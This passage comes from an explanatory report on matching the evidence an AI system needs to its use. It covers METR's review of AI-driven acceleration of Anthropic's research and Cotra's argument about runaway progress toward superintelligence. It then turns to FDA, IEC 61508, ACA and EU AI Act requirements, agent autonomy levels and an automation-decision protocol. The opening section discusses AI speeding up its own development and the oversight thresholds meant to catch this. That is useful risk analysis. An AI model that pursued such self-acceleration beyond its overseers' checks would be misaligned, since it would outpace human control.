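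METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the effect therefore probably comes from people working with AI, so the assessment is more evidence of assistance than of automation.

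Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, which gave it some incentive to be gentle. It said publicly that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

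The right way to read an estimate of two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, depends on its use. A company selling an AI research assistant could safely advertise only the lower end. Someone who needs assurance that progress hasn't doubled has to look at the upper end, and none of METR's main figures provides that assurance.

Once a model passes nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer show that the model's ability is below any higher limit. Anthropic's risk report had this problem in August. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Benzinga (2026) reported that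 Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

### How much danger to infer

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold and that the consequences are alarming. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She mainly argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed.

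In the example in Anthropic's policy, computing power still grows only threefold, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach an 81-fold improvement. That is three years' worth of algorithmic progress, so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times as much labour, which she raises to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If better AI then speeds up the researchers further, progress could compound, and she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration.

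Staff at Anthropic similarly estimated that the best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster. But this figure came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The tenfold estimate also depends heavily on the assumed formula. If labour counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, tripling the pace would take only about five times as much labour.

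Other measures of productivity are no more reliable. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that their effective output more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Even a correct productivity figure wouldn't measure the pace of progress, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

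The benchmarks behind the main estimate also favour work with clear answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress seemed to accelerate when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that it may have accelerated less on tasks that are harder to verify. That acceleration suggests that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

Cotra's claim that the threshold has been crossed is plausible but unproven. METR compared recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace as its baseline. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR thinks possible, progress could have doubled by METR's measure without reaching the threshold. However, Cotra quotes the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

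Crossing Anthropic's early-warning threshold does not mean that a catastrophe is likely, either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. But if the pace of progress has doubled, a conclusion about one set of models goes out of date in half the time, and Anthropic's policy requires a new risk report only every three to six months.

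## Standards and laws that tie the evidence required to the use

AI companies wrote the thresholds in the previous section for their own models. Regulators and standards bodies also decide how much evidence a system needs before people rely on it, and many of them base the amount on what the system is for.

### The FDA's draft framework

The clearest example is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI whose results support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes drug discovery, and it excludes office uses such as drafting documents if they can't affect patients or the reliability of a study. It isn't binding and was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025, according to Henderson (2026) in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*.

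The framework has seven steps. A company states the question, defines the context of use, rates the risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, reports the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The context of use is a written statement of the question the model answers, the model's role in the decision, and the conditions in which people use it. It must also mention any other evidence that will help answer the question.

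The risk rating combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, given the severity and likelihood of the harm. Companies should rate the consequence without considering how they use the model, so a human check can lower the influence but not the consequence.

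The FDA describes a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In past trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. The company now wants a model to predict, from lab results and other initial data, who is at low risk and can go home. The first row of the table is the FDA's example, and the other two are invented uses of the same model.

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
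|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides who goes home after the dose | High | High, because someone could have the reaction far from help | High |
| A doctor examines each participant and decides, with the prediction as one of several inputs | Low | High | Medium |
| Everyone stays for 24 hours, and it helps a nurse choose whom to phone a week later about mild headaches | Low | Low | Low |

The model makes the same errors in all three uses, but the company needs much more evidence for the first. The FDA may ask for very little if the use is low-risk, but for a high-risk use it may ask how the company built the model, where the training data came from, and how the model did on separate test data, with a confidence interval for every result. If a person takes part in the decision, the company should test the person and the model together. The trials with doctors show why, since the model still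 has high influence when a doctor nearly always accepts its prediction.

The draft asks for stricter performance criteria at higher risk but gives no numbers. Suppose 60 participants in past trials had the reaction, and the model rated all 60 as high risk. By the 3/n rule, the model could still miss up to 5% of such people. If 2% of the 1,000 participants in a new trial would have the reaction, that is 20 people, and the model could miss one of them, who would then have it at home. That evidence is more than enough for the phone calls, but the company and the FDA would have to decide whether it is enough to send people home. Better evidence would be slow to collect, because at a rate of 2%, observing 60 reactions takes about 3,000 participants.

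Influence can also be hard to rate, as the FDA's other example shows. Drug B is an injection in multi-dose vials. An AI system checks the fill level of every vial from images, and staff measure the volume in a sample from each batch. The FDA rates the consequence as high but the influence as low, because staff also measure a sample, and so rates the risk as medium. This is reasonable for a fault that affects a whole batch. But if 1% of the vials are badly filled and staff measure 50 of them, there is about a 61% chance that the sample contains no bad vial. For occasional bad vials the AI is nearly the only check, so its influence is high. Whether a batch is acceptable and whether a single vial is acceptable are probably best rated as separate questions.

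When the evidence is insufficient, the company can test more or improve the model. It can also change how the model is used by adding other evidence so that the model has less influence, introducing controls, or narrowing the context of use.

The first three steps come from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for physics-based simulations of medical devices. If a simulated hip implant bends as a real one does under several loads, the laws of mechanics give engineers good reason to trust the simulation for loads in between. No comparable law connects the sentences a hospital has used to test a translation model with the next sentence a doctor writes. So although the FDA could borrow the standard's method for deciding how much evidence a use needs, AI developers have to rely much more on testing with representative data.

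The FDA is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper (FDA, 2026), published in August, asks for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework places devices on two axes, based on how independently they act and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports this structure but wants the FDA to refine it. The harder disagreements will probably be about where a particular device falls on each axis and how much evidence its position requires.

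### Numerical safety targets

Some older standards do set numerical limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level sets a maximum probability that it fails when needed. The last column applies the 3/n rule.

| Level | Highest allowed chance of failure | Failure-free trials needed to show this |
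|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

(Rabanser and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 for SIL 4, which is the other end of that level's range.)

The level a system needs depends on the application. Suppose the pressure in a boiler becomes dangerous once a year, and the owner accepts one explosion in 1,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. If the boiler also has a relief valve that fails once in 100 times, independently of the shutdown, the shutdown may fail up to once in 10 times, and SIL 1 is enough.

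In aviation, the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this in flight would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, more than 800 years without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent parts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. This calculation doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so aviation rules control how developers write and check it.

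Targets like these are hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model because a failure rate only applies to a particular mix of inputs. The designers of a boiler shutdown system can list the conditions it will face, but nobody can list everything people might ask a language model. Even within one narrow task, the failure rate can vary widely with the inputs. In the Seattle study, 7% of the machine-translated Spanish sections and 92% of the Somali ones had clinically important errors. At those rates, a hospital that translated nine Spanish sections for every Somali one would have an error rate of 15.5%, and a hospital that translated equal numbers would have one of 49.5%.

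Redundancy also helps less, since different models often learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes. If two models each get 1% of sheets wrong, both are wrong on 1 sheet in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but on about 1 in 500 if they share a fifth of their errors.

Narrowing the use makes a target more practical, much as an operating domain does for a driverless car. A hospital that uses a model only for children's discharge sheets in Spanish can sample those sheets and estimate an error rate for them. Showing that the rate is below the 0.5% ceiling discussed earlier takes about 600 error-free sheets, but a SIL 4 target would take 30,000. At 20 sheets a day, collecting 30,000 would take about four years, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

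### The US rule on machine translation

Some laws avoid the problem of measuring error rates by requiring a person to check the output in certain uses. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. As issued in 2024, the rule that implements it requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

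- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The discharge sheet clearly qualifies. The cousin's email and the shop's product page fall outside the rule because neither is part of a federally funded health programme. An appointment reminder is less clear, because its language is simple but a wrong date could cause a missed appointment.

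Hospitals can apply this rule without estimating anything, which is an advantage. But the rule doesn't depend on how often the AI fails or how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose, with the invented figures used earlier, that a new model gets 0.5% of sheets wrong. Using it unchecked would cost the hospital $251 per sheet, including the average loss from errors, but would break the rule. Using the older model, with its 5% error rate and a reviewer who catches half of the errors, would comply, but the hospital would send out five times as many faulty sheets and its cost would rise to $1,259 per sheet.

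The requirement is still a sensible default while machine translation can be as uneven as it was in Seattle, because many hospitals have no measurements for each language. Where a hospital has good measurements, limiting the share of faulty sheets that reach families would protect patients more directly.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets duties according to how an AI system is used, though it has separate rules for general-purpose models. A language model that drafts a job advertisement is not high-risk, but a system that uses the same model to rank applicants generally is. Srivastava and Sah list credit scoring, medical devices, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement among the sectors with high-risk systems.

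The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before sale, document them, monitor them afterwards and design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act specifically mentions the danger of relying on a system too much. But it doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and it requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

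A system in one of the listed areas can escape the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. This resembles the FDA's model influence and is just as hard to judge from a description. Software that sorts job applications for a recruiter may look preparatory, but if the recruiter reads only the first 20, it decides who gets considered. (The Act closes part of this gap by always treating systems that profile people in the listed areas as high-risk.)

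Translating discharge sheets is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, because translation isn't on its list of such uses. Software that counts as a medical device could still be high-risk. The two laws can therefore treat the same sheet very differently.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

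### Choosing how much freedom to give an AI agent

Requiring human oversight doesn't specify what the person should do, which matters most for agents that take hundreds of steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents need more than a person in the loop and describe three oversight practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent. Auditing might be enough for the shop's product page, but it would come too late for the discharge sheet.

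Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and stop it. They treat the level as a design choice, separate from the model's capability, and suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

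An inspector can measure much of this today by checking whether the software waits for approval and by testing how much help the agent needs to reach a given success rate. Setting the highest acceptable level for a particular use still requires judgement. Like Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the levels describe only the user's formal role, not whether an approver reads what they approve.

Srivastava and Sah, whose formula for expected loss appeared earlier, try to measure automation on a scale from 0 to 1. They score who makes the decision, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people notice a failure, and use the highest of the three scores. An agent that acts by itself therefore scores 1 even if someone can stop it instantly. Their own examples don't follow the scale. A trading system in which people approve unusual orders gets 0.3, although the scale gives human approval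 0.5.

An organisation can measure two parts of Srivastava and Sah's formula. Tests with known answers give the failure rate, and trials with planted errors give the share of failures that get past the checks. Severity is harder to measure, especially for rare disasters. Nobody has yet estimated how quickly losses rise with the automation score. Srivastava and Sah leave this to future work and think it would take records of more than 500 incidents.

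Their figures for Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost $440 million, show how weak a guess can be. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure does harm, then treat the single loss as if it were the average and infer that each software release had a 98% chance of failing. By the same reasoning, a lottery winner could conclude that the ticket was almost certain to win. The example also gives little support to their argument for spending more on oversight, because by their own numbers better testing would cut the expected loss to $45 million and better oversight only to about $74 million.

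They also invent a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. Human review reduces the share of failures that take effect from 85% to 15%. After paying $100,000 for the review, the lender is $950,000 better off each month. But if reviewers let 66% of the failures through, as the doctors did with CORA's wrong answers, the gain drops to $185,000. A lender would need to measure what share of failures its reviewers catch before relying on either figure.

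### A protocol for deciding when not to automate

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a procedure for deciding whether to automate a role at all. The three work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander. A role has to pass five gates in order and then a final check:

| Gate | Question | What happens if the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Would automation save at least 15%? | The person keeps the role |
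| Tacit knowledge | Would the firm lose know-how that nobody can write down? | The person keeps the role |
| Resilience | Could the firm cope if the AI failed? | The person keeps the role |
| Regulation | Do rules require human oversight, or might they later? | The AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Trust | Would customers, staff or the public lose trust? | The AI assists and a person decides |
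| Combined risk | Do several moderate risks add up to a large one? | The AI does the work and a person supervises |

Each of the four risks gets a score from 0 to 1, and a role fails a gate if the score reaches 0.70. The combined check sets a limit of 0.60 on the weighted average. In the paper's stylised examples, invoice entry passes every check, managers' coaching of staff fails on trust, and senior reviews of software architecture fail on tacit knowledge.

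The cost model in this report leaves out most of these long-term risks. A hospital that stops employing translators may save money for years, then find that nobody can check the AI's work or take over when the system goes down.

Some of the protocol's inputs are facts that a firm can look up, such as costs, training time and whether a manual backup exists. Others, such as the effect on staff morale, are rated from 1 to 5, and nobody has measured how well two analysts' ratings would agree. The lab set the weights and limits by consensus. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet. They assume that the regulatory risk score rises by 0.05 a year as governments demand more oversight, but the EU's postponement shows that rules can also be relaxed.

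A separate warning appears when AI does at least 80% of a process, measured by working time. One human step that a regulator requires cancels the warning, but a human step the firm keeps voluntarily does not. This is odd, because the voluntary step might be just as useful when the AI fails.

The protocol's most important omission is the AI's success rate. Its 40 inputs include the impact of an error but not how often the AI makes one. A model that succeeds 60% of the time could therefore get the same four risk scores as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. The difference can affect the result only at the first gate, and only if the firm counts errors as a cost.

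In the invented figures for the discharge sheet, reviewed AI translation costs $9 in fees and a translator costs $20, so AI saves 55% and passes the first gate. Including the cost of errors raises the totals to $509 and $520, which cuts the saving to 2%, and the translator keeps the job. Under the protocol, a firm counts direct savings by default but may count other benefits if it documents them, so both calculations are allowed.
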